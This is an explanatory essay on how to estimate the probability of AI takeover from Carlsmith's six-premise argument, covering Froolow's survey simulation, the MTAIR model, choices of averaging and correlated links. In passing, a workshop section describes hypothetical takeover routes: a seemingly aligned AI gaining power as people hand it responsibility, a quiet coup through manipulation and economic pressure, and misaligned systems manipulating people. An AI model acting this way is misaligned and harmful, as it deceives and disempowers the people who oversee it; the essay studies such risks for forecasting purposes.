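| Reviewers' medians | Matches the reviewers' answers | 10% of the distribution is above 17%, and 5% is above 27% |
| Medians of the selected reviewers | Matches the reviewers' answers | Half of the distribution is below 1%, and 10% is above 15% |
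| Carlsmith's figures | Same for every link, and gradually increased | The median falls from 5% to about 0.75%, and the mean barely changes |

The third and fourth rows seem to describe almost the same setting, read from two different graphs. The highest tenth of results starts at 17% in the third row and 15% in the fourth, a small difference that could come from a different selection of reviewers, random sampling or reading values off a chart. Both rows differ more from the second, where multiplying the medians gives 9.15%. When each premise's probability has a spread as wide as the reviewers' disagreement, half of the results are below 1%.

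The article describes these curves as showing what share of experts would give each total. For example, it says about 5% of experts put the risk above 27%. But three of the twelve reviewers (25%) gave totals of 30% or more. Four of the twelve gave totals below 1%, while half of the simulated totals were that low.

The mismatch arises partly because the model samples the probability of each premise separately. A reviewer who thought catastrophe likely tended to give high answers throughout, but the model usually combines one reviewer's high answer with another's low one.

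### Widening every link

The last row of the table shows the team's direct test of Froolow's result. The team started with Carlsmith's six figures and no spread, which gives his original 5%. It then added the same amount of spread, measured in log-odds, to all six links and increased that spread step by step, keeping each link's median at Carlsmith's figure.

The median of the product drops steadily, reaching about 0.75% at the widest spread in the team's graph. Even the upper quartile, the level that three quarters of the results fall below, eventually drops. A reader who looked only at these lines would think that being less sure about the links lowers the risk. The team calls this an illusion because it thinks the mean is the right summary.

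The mean falls slightly because the model holds each link's median fixed instead of its mean. Suppose the log-odds of every link have a standard deviation of 2. The catastrophe link still has a median of 95%, but its mean falls to about 87%, because there is far more room below 95% than above it. The means of the two links at 40% rise to about 44%. The six means multiply to about 4.1%, compared with 5.1% for the original figures.

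For the curves in this test, more uncertainty lowers the median of the product. According to the article, this also holds for distributions of any shape, but the earlier example of links that are occasionally zero is a counterexample.

### Mixing in the outside view

The model combines what forecasters call an inside view, an estimate built from the steps of a process, with an outside view, an estimate based on how similar cases turned out. The team didn't want the final answer to depend on Carlsmith's premises alone.

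For the outside view, the article discusses five groups of comparable cases.

| AI catastrophe as a case of | The argument | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A new intelligent species | Humans displaced other animals because intelligence brings power, so smarter machines might displace humans | Raises it |
| Predictions of human extinction | Such predictions have often been wrong, even when detailed arguments supported them | Lowers it |
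| Claims that this century is the most important | Any given century is unlikely to be the decisive one, but today's economic growth is too fast to last, so a dramatic change may be near | Could go either way |
| Forecasts of the distant future | Forecasters get little feedback on whether their methods work | Lowers confidence in any detailed forecast |
| Predictions about transformative technology | People have often expected too much of new technologies | Lowers it |

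The article gives "sleepwalk bias" as one reason to doubt predictions of extinction. This is the tendency to underestimate how hard people will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. A warning often takes the form "this will happen unless we act", and anyone who reads it as a plain prediction ignores the chance that people will act.

For the last group, the article quotes participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. One team of superforecasters expected AI progress to stall this decade, as it had after earlier bursts, but it hadn't stalled by late 2026.

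Users read the considerations and then set two overall credences, each from 0 (these arguments imply no risk) to 1 (they imply certain catastrophe), rather than entering a base rate for each group. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* reproduces the diagram, in which the six premises lead to one probability of catastrophe, the outside-view arguments lead to another, and a separate block of weights combines them into a final probability.

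There are three sets of weights:

- **Between the two views.** The outside view always has a weight of 1. If the user gives Carlsmith's premises a weight of 3, they count three times as much.
- **Within Carlsmith's premises.** The user can give more weight to some reviewers than to others, or to their own answers.
- **Within the outside view.** The user divides the weight between the two overall credences.

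The weights express how much the user trusts each source relative to the others. If the premises give 5% and the outside view gives 20%, an ordinary weighted average is 12.5% with equal weights and 8.75% if the premises get three times the weight of the outside view. The model can't determine which weights are right, so choosing them brings back some of the judgement that splitting the problem into six links was meant to make explicit. The weighting may also count the same doubt twice, because a reviewer who distrusts long abstract arguments may already have lowered their answers for that reason.

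A more recent example shows how much this step can matter. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works through eleven claims about AI risk to reach an inside view of 42.22%, then lowers it to 17.42% after allowing for other considerations. The author previously used a different adjustment, which reduced the risk by more than a factor of ten, and now considers that method completely wrong. Most of the increase since the earlier estimate came from changing the adjustment rather than from new evidence about AI.

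### Criticisms from a workshop

After the model came out, a team member discussed it with fellows of PIBBSS, a research programme that brings people from other disciplines into AI safety, and posted the fellows' comments under the article. Most of the criticisms were about the premises.

The fellows thought that the premise requiring $1 trillion of damage before disempowerment fitted badly with several kinds of takeover. An AI that appears to be aligned might gain power legally as people hand it more responsibility, or an AI might carry out a quiet coup through manipulation and economic pressure. Neither has to destroy anything first. Taking the premise literally therefore excludes these takeovers, and interpreting it loosely changes the question Carlsmith asked. The fellows also weren't sure whether money spent on defence should count towards the trillion.

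**"Alignment is hard" covers many situations.** The fellows took this premise to mean that at least one APS system is misaligned, and that any particular system people deploy has a reasonable chance of being misaligned. Other APS systems could still be aligned. A careful developer might have a safe system while a reckless competitor has a dangerous one. Anyone estimating high-impact failure therefore has to average over very different situations, as in this invented example:

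| Situation, given that alignment is hard | Share of cases | Chance of high-impact failure | Share of cases after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned systems already help with defence | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Early accidents have led to a strong human response | 30% | 50% | 25% |
| A misaligned system improves too fast for anyone to respond | 20% | 90% | 30% |
| Progress is slow, but every system is misaligned | 20% | 90% | 30% |

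The overall chance of high-impact failure here is 60%. The estimate for the disempowerment link has to use the mixture in the last column, because the two most dangerous situations make up 60% of the cases where the failure has happened, compared with 40% of all cases. Few people could make this adjustment reliably in their heads, and the model's single slider for each link doesn't help them do it.

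Several fellows wanted to split the alignment premise into two questions, one about how likely people are to build misaligned APS systems and one about how hard it is to build aligned ones. They also wanted the model to account for whether developers can detect misalignment, since that affects what developers deploy.

The timelines slider is for when APS systems will be possible, but most published forecasts are about AGI or transformative AI. Forecasters often define AGI by performance on a set of tests and transformative AI by its effect on the world. A system could pass many tests of short tasks and still be unable to plan a takeover. Researchers also disagree about the order in which these systems will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has argued that APS systems will probably come before transformative AI and perhaps before AGI, while the researcher Matthew Barnett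 expects AGI first. Copying an AGI forecast into the slider could therefore make the estimate too high or too low.

The fellows concluded that APS systems are less well understood than AGI. A reader disagreed, arguing that AGI is the vaguer idea and that the definition of APS systems at least tries to describe the abilities that would make an AI dangerous.

**"Advanced capability" is too vague.** The fellows suggested replacing it with measurable abilities, such as hacking, spreading propaganda or manipulating markets. The order in which abilities appear also matters. If AI systems understand their situation before they can plan well, they might try to manipulate people so clumsily that people notice and treat it as a warning. If they become highly capable first, a system might do something extremely dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon, without any larger plan.

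The fellows thought the model gave the outside view too little weight by default. They recommended equal weights for the premises and the outside view, partly because financial markets in 2023 weren't behaving as if transformative AI was near. They also pointed out that few people outside the field had examined the arguments about alignment closely.

They also raised two larger objections. The chain's form may bias it towards optimism, and a catastrophe might come from rapid social change without any AI seeking power. More accurate answers to the six questions wouldn't fix either problem.

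### Other simulations of the six premises

Carlsmith ran a rough simulation with the same premises in 2021, and Froolow ran another in 2022 as a check, using the reviewers' unadjusted answers. The MTAIR model started from largely the same answers as Froolow's check but drew from curves fitted to them. Its results were lopsided in the same direction, so that pattern doesn't depend on whether a simulation uses the raw answers or a smooth curve. All three simulations drew the probability of each premise independently, or nearly so.

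There doesn't appear to be a later Monte Carlo version of the same six premises. Froolow's 2023 follow-up drew the dates of events at random but gave each link a fixed probability, and more recent simulations of losing control of AI use different steps.

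## Which average of the distribution is the probability of takeover?

If a probability is a rate at which someone would bet, as it was for the Future Fund, the right average is the arithmetic mean. With that average, the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe in Froolow's survey is a little under 10%, rather than the 1.6% given by the geometric mean of odds. Froolow used the geometric mean of odds because it has a good record for combining several people's forecasts, but applied it to 5,000 simulated results, none of which was anyone's forecast.

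### Taking the 1.6% apart

Going from 18.7% to 1.6% means dividing by about 11.7. That division has three parts:

| Change to the calculation | Before | After | Divides the risk by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the answers for each link arithmetically, not by the geometric mean of odds | 18.7% | 9.74% | 1.92 |
| Draw the answers at random, and average the products arithmetically | 9.74% | 9.65% | 1.01 |
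| Average the products by the geometric mean of odds | 9.65% | 1.6% | 6.0 |

On a logarithmic scale, where the parts add up to the total, the first change accounts for about a quarter of the fall and the last for nearly all the rest. The random drawing, the only step that brings in uncertainty, accounts for less than 1%.

### Averaging over possible worlds

Suppose that exactly one of several possible worlds is the real one, and that the risk of catastrophe differs between them. The overall risk is

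P(catastrophe) = P(world 1) × P(catastrophe | world 1) + P(world 2) × P(catastrophe | world 2) + …

This rule is the law of total probability. The right-hand side is the arithmetic mean of the risks, weighted by how likely each world is.

One of Froolow's readers used it to check the headline figure. If 7.6% of worlds have a risk above 35%, the average risk must be more than 7.6% × 35%, or 2.66%, even if every other world is safe. About 5% of worlds have a risk of at least 50%, which raises the minimum to about 3.4%. That is twice the headline figure and too high for the Future Fund's largest prize.

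Ross, a reader who worked at the FTX Foundation but had no part in the prize, gave an example with two coins. One is fair. The other is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, and the player doesn't know which. The player wins $80 if both coins land heads and loses $20 otherwise, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%.

The arithmetic mean is 25%, which makes the game worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of the odds is 0.0985, or a probability of about 9%. (Ross gave the answer as 9.85%, which is the odds.) At 9%, the player would lose $11 on average and should refuse the game. But over 100 games, each with a newly chosen second coin, the player would win about 25 and lose about 75, for a profit of around $500.

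The philosopher Henry Kyburg argued in a 1987 paper, now online as *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013), that a person's probability for an event must equal the mean of that person's second-order distribution. So nobody can consistently hold a distribution over worlds that averages 9.65% and also believe that the risk is 1.6%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl goes further in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?* (2013), arguing that probabilities of probabilities add nothing to the representation of uncertainty. That seems right for a single bet, because two distributions with the same mean justify the same bet, but the spread may still matter for other decisions.

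Another problem with the geometric mean of odds is that it depends on how someone divides up the uncertainty. Ross described three ways to draw a ball in two steps, first picking an urn and then picking a ball from it. The overall chance of a dangerous ball is 10% in all three. The last column below adds the geometric mean for each.

| Urns | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
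| Half have 9.9% dangerous balls, half have 10.1% | 10% | 10% |
| Half have 1%, half have 19% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Nine in ten have 0.1%, one in ten has 99.1% | 10% | 0.3% |

The person drawing the ball faces the same danger each time. The geometric mean falls only because more of the uncertainty is about which urn is chosen rather than which ball is drawn from it.

Froolow suggested in a footnote that a scoring rule might justify the geometric mean, but later withdrew the remark. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the risks in the different worlds have an arithmetic mean of m, then a forecast of r has an expected score of

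m(1 − r)² + (1 − m)r²

This formula depends on the distribution only through m, and the score is lowest when r = m. The same is true of the logarithmic score, another common rule. A forecaster who believed Froolow's distribution would therefore do best by reporting 9.65% under either rule.

### The case for the geometric mean

The geometric mean of odds comes from a different problem, that of combining several people's forecasts of the same event. Statisticians call the arithmetic mean of the forecasts a linear pool. For a yes-or-no event, they call the geometric mean of the odds a logarithmic pool, because it amounts to averaging the logarithms of the odds.

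In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, recommended the geometric mean of odds as the default. Sevilla's main evidence was a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues of 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, in which it beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. One of Sevilla's readers then tested it on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus:

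| Brier score (lower is better) | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recent forecasts count for more | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| All forecasts count equally | 0.130 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean did best in both comparisons, but giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the scores about twice as much as changing the average did.

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), also reports that logarithmic pooling typically does better on real data, citing the Satopää study. But *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated runs of an automated forecaster, found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat ordinary averaging.

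Extreme forecasts can contain a lot of information, and the geometric mean of odds gives them more influence than the arithmetic mean does, as it did with the extreme survey answers. Suppose an outsider puts an event at 10% and an insider lowers their estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The arithmetic mean falls only from 5.05% to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

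A reader of Alex Mennen's essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated a case where this extra sensitivity helps. In the simulation, experts follow the same stream of news, and each makes a forecast at a random moment. Those who forecast later know more and tend to give more extreme forecasts. Averaging log-odds gives these forecasts more influence, and it did better than averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings.

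Another argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether someone pools the forecasts before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give an event 10% and 50%, and both then see evidence that is three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Their probabilities rise to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 50% when the forecasts are pooled after the update, but 56% when they are pooled before it.

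Mennen replied that evidence should also change how much we trust each expert. The expert who said 50% had given the new evidence a higher probability, by a ratio of 5 to 3, and so now deserves more weight. Weighting the experts' updated estimates of 75% and 25% in that ratio gives 56%, so the arithmetic mean is consistent.

The best pool can also depend on the scoring rule, as Neyman and Tim Roughgarden show in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021). Someone who would otherwise pick at random between the same two forecasts, 10% and 50%, can improve their expected Brier score by 0.04 by reporting the arithmetic mean, 30%. The improvement is the same whether or not the event happens, and no other forecast guarantees a larger one. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast with the largest guaranteed improvement is 25%, which is calculated from the geometric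 mean of the odds.

This is consistent with the earlier result, in which the arithmetic mean did best under both rules. That result assumed the forecaster believed their distribution, whereas here the forecaster wants an improvement that holds however the event turns out.

### Objections from Ord and Mennen

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the Fermi paper, objected to using the geometric mean in every case. Imagine a choice between a certain gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500. One expert gives the gamble a 10% chance of paying and another gives it 0.1%. The gamble is worth about 25 with the arithmetic mean but only about 5 with the geometric mean of odds, so it is the better choice only with the arithmetic mean.

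Ord thought the arithmetic mean did better here, and made the example more extreme. If the second expert said 0.0000001%, someone using the geometric mean would reject the gamble even if the prize were a thousand times larger. That seemed "crazy" to Ord, since one of the two experts still gives a 10% chance of winning.

The arithmetic mean of the probabilities can fail too. In Ord's example, one expert gives an institution a 10% chance of closing in any year, and another gives it 0.1%. Those figures imply expected lifetimes of 10 and 1,000 years, which average 505 years. But the arithmetic mean of the annual probabilities is 5.05%, which implies a lifetime of only about 20 years, while the geometric mean implies about 100 years.

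Ord's solution was to calculate the quantity that matters under each estimate and then average the results. For a gamble with a fixed prize, or a single catastrophe that does a fixed amount of harm, that quantity is proportional to the probability, so his method is equivalent to using the arithmetic mean of the probabilities.

Sometimes no average of several estimates gives the right probability. Ord imagined three players who each get one card from a jack, a queen and a king, with the highest card winning. The first and second players each look at their own card and give the third a 50% chance of winning, so any average of their estimates is 50%. But neither can have the king, or they would have said 0%, so the third player is certain to win.

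Less contrived cases have the same problem. In Mennen's example, two experts start at 50% on a claim, and each drops to 25% after finding independent evidence against it. Their combined evidence should lower the probability to 10%, below either forecast. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the geometric mean of odds is exact when two reports repeat the same evidence, but the odds should be multiplied when the evidence is independent.

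Mennen's main objection is that the geometric mean of odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the arithmetic mean gives each event a third. A reader suggested scaling the results so that they total 100%. Mennen answered that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

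Sevilla accepted part of this criticism and revised the advice, recommending the arithmetic mean for combining models whose assumptions exclude one another and the geometric mean of odds for combining forecasts from experts who have each taken everything they know into account.

### Possible worlds or forecasts?

The choice of average for Froolow's simulation therefore depends on what the 5,000 synthetic estimates represent. Froolow treated them as worlds we might live in. Only one of those worlds can be real, so the arithmetic mean would be the right average even under Sevilla's advice.

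A reader called Linch gave the best defence of Froolow's choice of the geometric mean. Linch argued that the data was "essentially a glorified survey of rationalists", so it was closer to forecasts than to objective chances. But Linch still thought Froolow had been far too confident in that choice.

A difficulty with this defence is that nobody made the forecasts that Froolow averaged. In the simulation of experts following the news, extreme forecasts deserved more weight because the people who made them tended to know more. A synthetic estimate of 0.01% is low because the computer happened to combine low answers, not because anyone had special knowledge. Averaging each respondent's own total would avoid this problem, but it would change how the answers for different links vary together.

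As a compromise, Ross proposed pooling the answers for each link geometrically, using distributions for the links, running the chain, and taking the arithmetic mean of the results. Ross didn't calculate a figure for Froolow's survey, but if the links are independent and the pooled values are the means of their distributions, the result is 18.7%, which is higher than the Future Fund's 15%.

The pooled values could instead be the medians, with the respondents' disagreement as the spread around them. All six medians are above 50%, so the spread pulls each link's mean towards the ordinary average of the answers, and the total towards 9.7%. Neither version gives a total close to 1.6%.

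Froolow replied that there might be no principled reason to prefer either average for this data, and that both were poor substitutes for the whole distribution. The original essay compares the averages to the average number of legs per person, which is slightly below two and so doesn't match any actual person.

The comparison works for trousers, because no customer has 1.97 legs, but not for probabilities. As another reader pointed out, if a coin toss decides whether we face a 3% risk or a 33% risk, then before the toss we face an 18% risk, even though the risk isn't 18% under either outcome. Froolow noted that the prize announcement allowed entrants to use other conceptions of probability, but someone placing a bet still needs a single number.

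### Why the Fermi result survives

Sandberg and colleagues' Fermi calculation also takes an arithmetic mean, but of the chance that the galaxy is empty, which is approximately e⁻ᴺ when the expected number of civilisations is N. That chance is 37% when N is 1 and about 0.005% when N is 10.

When N is uncertain, the law of total probability gives

P(empty galaxy) = E[e⁻ᴺ]

This means calculating the chance of an empty galaxy for each possible N, then averaging those chances. Using single best guesses amounts to averaging N first and then applying the formula. That is why, in the paper's example with nine uncertain factors, best guesses made an empty galaxy practically impossible, while random draws gave it a 21.45% chance.

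The results differ because e⁻ᴺ falls steeply as N grows, then flattens out close to zero. A draw with N near zero makes an empty galaxy almost certain. A draw with N in the thousands can't offset that, because it can't lower the chance of an empty galaxy below zero.

Each run of the takeover simulation already produces a probability of takeover, so no further curve is needed and the overall probability is the mean of the runs. Uncertainty about independent links does not change that mean.

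This is also why counting the low draws works for the Fermi paradox but not for takeover. When N is far below 1, the galaxy is almost certainly empty, so the share of draws with a low N is close to the chance that we are alone. But takeover may or may not happen whether the risk is 2% or 50%, so the share of draws with a low risk is not the chance of avoiding takeover.

Uncertainty could lower the risk of takeover in a model with repeated chances of catastrophe. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers release ten AI systems and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 65%. Now suppose the figure is either 0% for all ten systems or 20% for all ten, with equal probability. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 45%, because there is a 50% chance that none of the systems is dangerous.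 Uncertainty doesn't have this effect in Froolow's chain, which goes through each link only once.

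## What happens when the links are correlated?

Froolow's simulation and the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) team's 2023 model both draw each link's value independently, so adding uncertainty has almost no effect on the mean. But someone who underestimates one link may well underestimate the others too, in which case independent draws give a mean that is too low. In Froolow's survey, multiplying each respondent's own six answers and averaging the products gives 17.3%, compared with 9.65% when the simulation mixes answers from different people.

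### Dependent events and shared errors

A premise chain already allows for dependence between the events, because each link's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. But this conditioning doesn't correct errors that affect several estimates at once. A forecaster who underestimates how capable AI systems will be is likely to give figures that are too low for both high-impact failure and disempowerment, even if they carefully condition one on the other.

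Nuclear engineers treat two kinds of dependence as separate problems. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls dependence between the failures themselves, as when a flood disables two pumps, "common-cause failure". It calls dependence between estimates that rest on the same data "state-of-knowledge correlation".

Suppose a plant has two pumps of the same model, and engineers think the chance that such a pump fails when needed is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The average is 5%, so drawing a separate value for each pump gives a 0.25% chance that both fail. But the pumps are identical, so the chance is either 1% for both or 9% for both. The chance that both fail is therefore the average of 0.01% and 0.81%, which is 0.41%. Adding an allowance for floods that could disable both pumps wouldn't correct this error. The NRC warns that accounting for shared causes of failure doesn't account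 for shared uncertainty about failure rates (the "state-of-knowledge correlation"), or vice versa, and that ignoring this correlation underestimates both the mean risk and the uncertainty around it.

### How correlation changes the mean

For two links, the general rule is

E[X × Y] = E[X] × E[Y] + cov(X, Y)

The last term is the covariance. It is the average, over the possible cases, of one link's difference from its mean multiplied by the other's. It is positive if the links tend to be high together and low together. Both pumps are always 4 percentage points from their mean in the same direction, so the covariance is 0.04², or 0.16%, which is the difference between 0.25% and 0.41%.

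With six links, the mean of the product is the product of the means plus a term for every group of two or more links that vary together. There are 15 pairs, so even weak correlations can add up. Suppose each link's standard deviation is 40% of its mean and each pair has a correlation of 0.25. Each pair then increases the product of the means by 4% (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4), and the 15 pairs together increase it by 60%. The terms for larger groups can raise or lower this total.

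Some correlations could be negative. If people respond to a harder alignment problem by deploying AI more cautiously, a high value for alignment difficulty would go with a lower value for high-impact failure, which would reduce the mean.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives the two-link formula and says the covariances probably aren't zero, but the model it describes has no covariance term. The omission could matter a lot. If Carlsmith's six figures are treated as medians and every link's log-odds has a standard deviation of 2, independent draws produce a mean of 4.1%. A correlation of 0.5 between every pair of log-odds raises the mean to about 12%, and full correlation to about 21%. Full correlation also keeps the median at 5.1%, because all six links are at their medians in the same run. The fall in the median that Froolow and the MTAIR team found therefore depends on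 drawing the links separately.

### Two forecasters who disagree about every link

One of Froolow's readers imagined two forecasters, Aida and Bjorn, whose opinions count equally. Aida gives every link 10%, for an overall probability of one in a million. Bjorn gives every link 99%, for an overall probability of about 94%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each forecaster's answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
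| Answers shuffled independently | 2.6% | 0.1% |

The 2.6% comes from raising the average answer, 54.5%, to the sixth power. When the simulation shuffles the answers, only one run in 64 uses Bjorn's answers for all six links, compared with half the runs when it keeps each person's answers together. The reader described the 47% as the right answer if either Aida or Bjorn might be correct, while shuffling assumes that each of them is probably correct about a few of the links.

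Using 54.5% for every link ignores that each estimate after the first is conditional on the earlier premises having come true. Bjorn thought the first premise almost certain and Aida thought it unlikely, so if it comes true, Bjorn's opinion should count for 91% instead of 50%. This raises the average for the second link from 54.5% to 91%. If the second premise also comes true, the average for the third link is 98%. Multiplying six averages updated in this way gives 47%.

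The same thing happens when several people's probabilities are averaged. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), two events that every person treats as independent will usually be dependent in the average, which some philosophers count as an objection to averaging. For Aida and Bjorn, the average probability that the first two premises both hold is 49.5%, while multiplying the average probabilities of the two premises gives 29.7%. The dependence seems reasonable here, since if the first premise came true, that would be a good reason to trust Bjorn about the second.

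Froolow preferred 0.4% as a summary because a higher average would hide the difference between Aida's estimate of one in a million and one of about 1%. But if there is an even chance that Bjorn is right, the risk is at least about 47%.

The geometric mean of odds is also a poor way to detect correlation. In this example, shuffling divides the arithmetic mean by 18 but the geometric mean of odds by only about 4. When the totals are small, pairing the answers differently hardly affects the geometric mean, as in Froolow's check with merged links. It changes here only because Bjorn's total is high.

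### The evidence from Froolow's survey

Another reader suggested a simple test. If people's answers to the six questions were unrelated, mixing different people's answers should give about the same distribution as multiplying each person's own. Froolow calculated both:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers shuffled independently | 9.65% | 1.6% |

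People who gave a high answer for one link tended to give high answers for others. Froolow concluded that shuffling might be lowering the result by about 50%, but didn't consider this a fatal problem when the uncertainty spans a factor of ten or more. It does matter for the prize question, because with the arithmetic mean, the shuffled answers give a risk well below the Future Fund's 15%, while the unshuffled answers give one slightly above it.

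The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Froolow noted that the two calculations wouldn't match perfectly even without correlation, because some respondents skipped questions. The simulation fills each link from the available answers, but nothing replaces a missing answer in a person's own total. If the spreadsheet multiplied only the answers a person gave, a skipped link would have counted as 100% and made that total too high. The survey is also small, so one respondent with a total of 90% adds about two percentage points to the mean of 42 people.

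Froolow also published a table of the correlations between the answers and highlighted those that were statistically significant at the 5% level. There were more significant correlations than chance would produce. Most involved the alignment question, and more were positive than negative. Froolow took this as some evidence of a general tendency towards optimism or pessimism but found the table reassuring overall, as did the reader who had imagined Aida and Bjorn.

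With 42 respondents, however, a correlation must exceed about 0.3 to reach that level. Even if every pair had a true correlation of 0.25, enough to add 60% to the mean in the earlier example, most of the correlations in the table might still fall below 0.3. A third reader objected that Froolow should have correlated the logarithms of the answers, since the model multiplies them. The same reader suspected that a few very optimistic people had too much influence.

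Only ten people gave answers below 10%, and three of them supplied more than half of those answers. If the low answers had been scattered at random, about 16 people would have given at least one, and probably nobody would have given three. Froolow accepted that this pointed to some correlation, but not enough to overturn the conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely.

Froolow defended the independent draws by citing the check that merged two pairs of links and hardly changed the geometric mean of odds. But that check restored the correlation within only two of the 15 pairs, and the geometric mean of odds barely responds to correlation.

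### A common cause or general optimism?

The answers might be correlated because several links depend on the same fact about AI, such as how powerful it becomes. If AI is more powerful, people will have stronger reasons to deploy it and to give it access to important systems, and they will find it harder to stop. A forecaster who expects very powerful AI should therefore give high probabilities for all of those links. Takeoff speed similarly affects several later steps in the MTAIR diagram. The reader who imagined Aida and Bjorn thought that alignment researchers differ in this way because they have different overall pictures of how AI will develop.

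The correlation could also come from how people answer surveys. Some are optimistic or pessimistic about everything, and some choose extreme numbers while others stay near 50% because anything else feels overconfident. The reader who proposed the test pointed out that if the correlation mainly reflects errors in reasoning, mixing different people's answers could be an advantage because it would break up the correlation. Mixing also produces far more combinations from a small survey.

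The two explanations lead to different estimates. If the differences between respondents are noise around the right values, the group's average is the best estimate for each link, and the estimate for the whole chain is 9.74%. Shuffling then gives about the right mean, though the spread of its results has little meaning. If instead each respondent's six answers form a rival view that might be correct as a whole, the mean is 17.3%. If both explanations are partly right, the estimate falls somewhere in between.

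Calling the pattern "general optimism" doesn't by itself justify removing it. Unless we know whether the optimists or the pessimists have better judgement, we should expect whichever group is wrong to be wrong about several links at once. To justify the lower estimate, we must also assume that optimism and pessimism cancel out in each link's average.

### Ways to include the correlation

The simplest change is to draw whole respondents, so that each run uses all six answers from one person. This keeps the correlations in the data, including any that come from people's answering habits, but it allows only 42 different results. A simulation could also draw whole respondents in some runs and mix answers from different respondents in the rest. An equal split would produce a mean of about 13.5% for Froolow's survey, but the survey gives no basis for choosing that split.

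Another option, which the reader who imagined Aida and Bjorn suggested, is a copula. This is a function that joins separate distributions together without changing any of them. A common version works as follows:

1. Choose a correlation for each pair of links.
2. Draw six values from bell curves that have those correlations.
3. Convert each value to a percentile of its bell curve.
4. For each link, use the value at that percentile of the link's own distribution.

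This would be a small change to the MTAIR model, which already draws log-odds from bell curves. The hard part is choosing the 15 correlations. If the answers of 42 people show a correlation of 0.25, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from just below zero to about 0.5. The MTAIR model relies on only about a dozen reviewers, so correlations estimated from their answers would be even less certain.

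When the correlations are unknown, a modeller can still calculate bounds on the result. A report from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, reviews methods for simulating correlated inputs and for calculating bounds under a chosen form of dependence. In the example based on Carlsmith's medians, full correlation gives a mean of 21%, the highest that any form of dependence can produce with those distributions.

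The NRC recommends using the same random draw for every component in a correlated group. That suits identical pumps, but using the same draw for all six links would assume they are fully correlated. The NRC also notes that including the correlation is often easier than working out whether it matters.

A modeller can also add the common cause to the model as its own node. Each run might first draw how capable AI systems become, then draw each link from a distribution that depends on the result. Critics can then dispute the proposed cause directly, and new evidence about AI capabilities changes all the affected links together. However, this method requires more estimates. Even if the node has only two levels, "high" and "low", six links that depend on it need twelve distributions instead of six, plus a probability for each level. If the links also share a cause that the modeller left out, they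 will still be correlated in ways the model doesn't include.

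## How much does the answer depend on the shape of the model?

The shape of the model can matter more than the probabilities put into it. If a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 1.6%. If safety requires six things to go right and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 98.4%. When the links are independent, adding uncertainty to their probabilities doesn't change the mean risk in either model, but it moves the two medians in opposite directions.

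Critics have often said that Carlsmith's chain has the wrong shape, but few have calculated a probability using a different one. Froolow did so in the 2023 follow-up essay, where allowing for the possibility that alignment is solved in time lowered the survey's estimate by about a third.

### Rewording a chain and replacing it

Anyone can rewrite a list of things that must go wrong as a list of things that would each prevent the catastrophe. In Carlsmith's case, humanity is safe if APS systems don't arrive (35%), or if they do but the incentives to build them are weak (20%), and so on through the six links:

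35% + 65% × 20% + 52% × 60% + 20.8% × 35% + 13.5% × 60% + 5.4% × 5% = 94.9%

The risk is still 5.1% after the rewording. Rewording doesn't change the result of a simulation either. If a run draws 40% for a link, the reworded link gets 60%, and the run gives the same risk.

The result changes when a model instead lists events that must all go right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives the usual terms. In a conjunctive model, catastrophe requires every listed condition, but in a disjunctive model any one is enough. The terms are easy to mix up because a disjunctive model of catastrophe is a conjunctive model of survival.

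Here is the earlier example of six links, each equally likely to be 10% or 90%, next to its mirror image:

| | Six things must go wrong | Six things must go right |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with every link fixed at 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Mean risk with links of 10% or 90% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Median risk with links of 10% or 90% | 0.07% | 99.9% |
| Lowest risk in any run | 0.0001% | 46.9% |
| Highest risk in any run | 53.1% | 99.9999% |

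Judging by the medians alone, a reader would find uncertainty reassuring in the first model and alarming in the second. The MTAIR team used this reversal to argue that both reactions are mistaken. It cited Michael Cohen's prize entry as an example of the second kind of model, but Cohen argued that catastrophe follows unless *one* of several things happens, so catastrophe requires that none of them happens, as in the first model.

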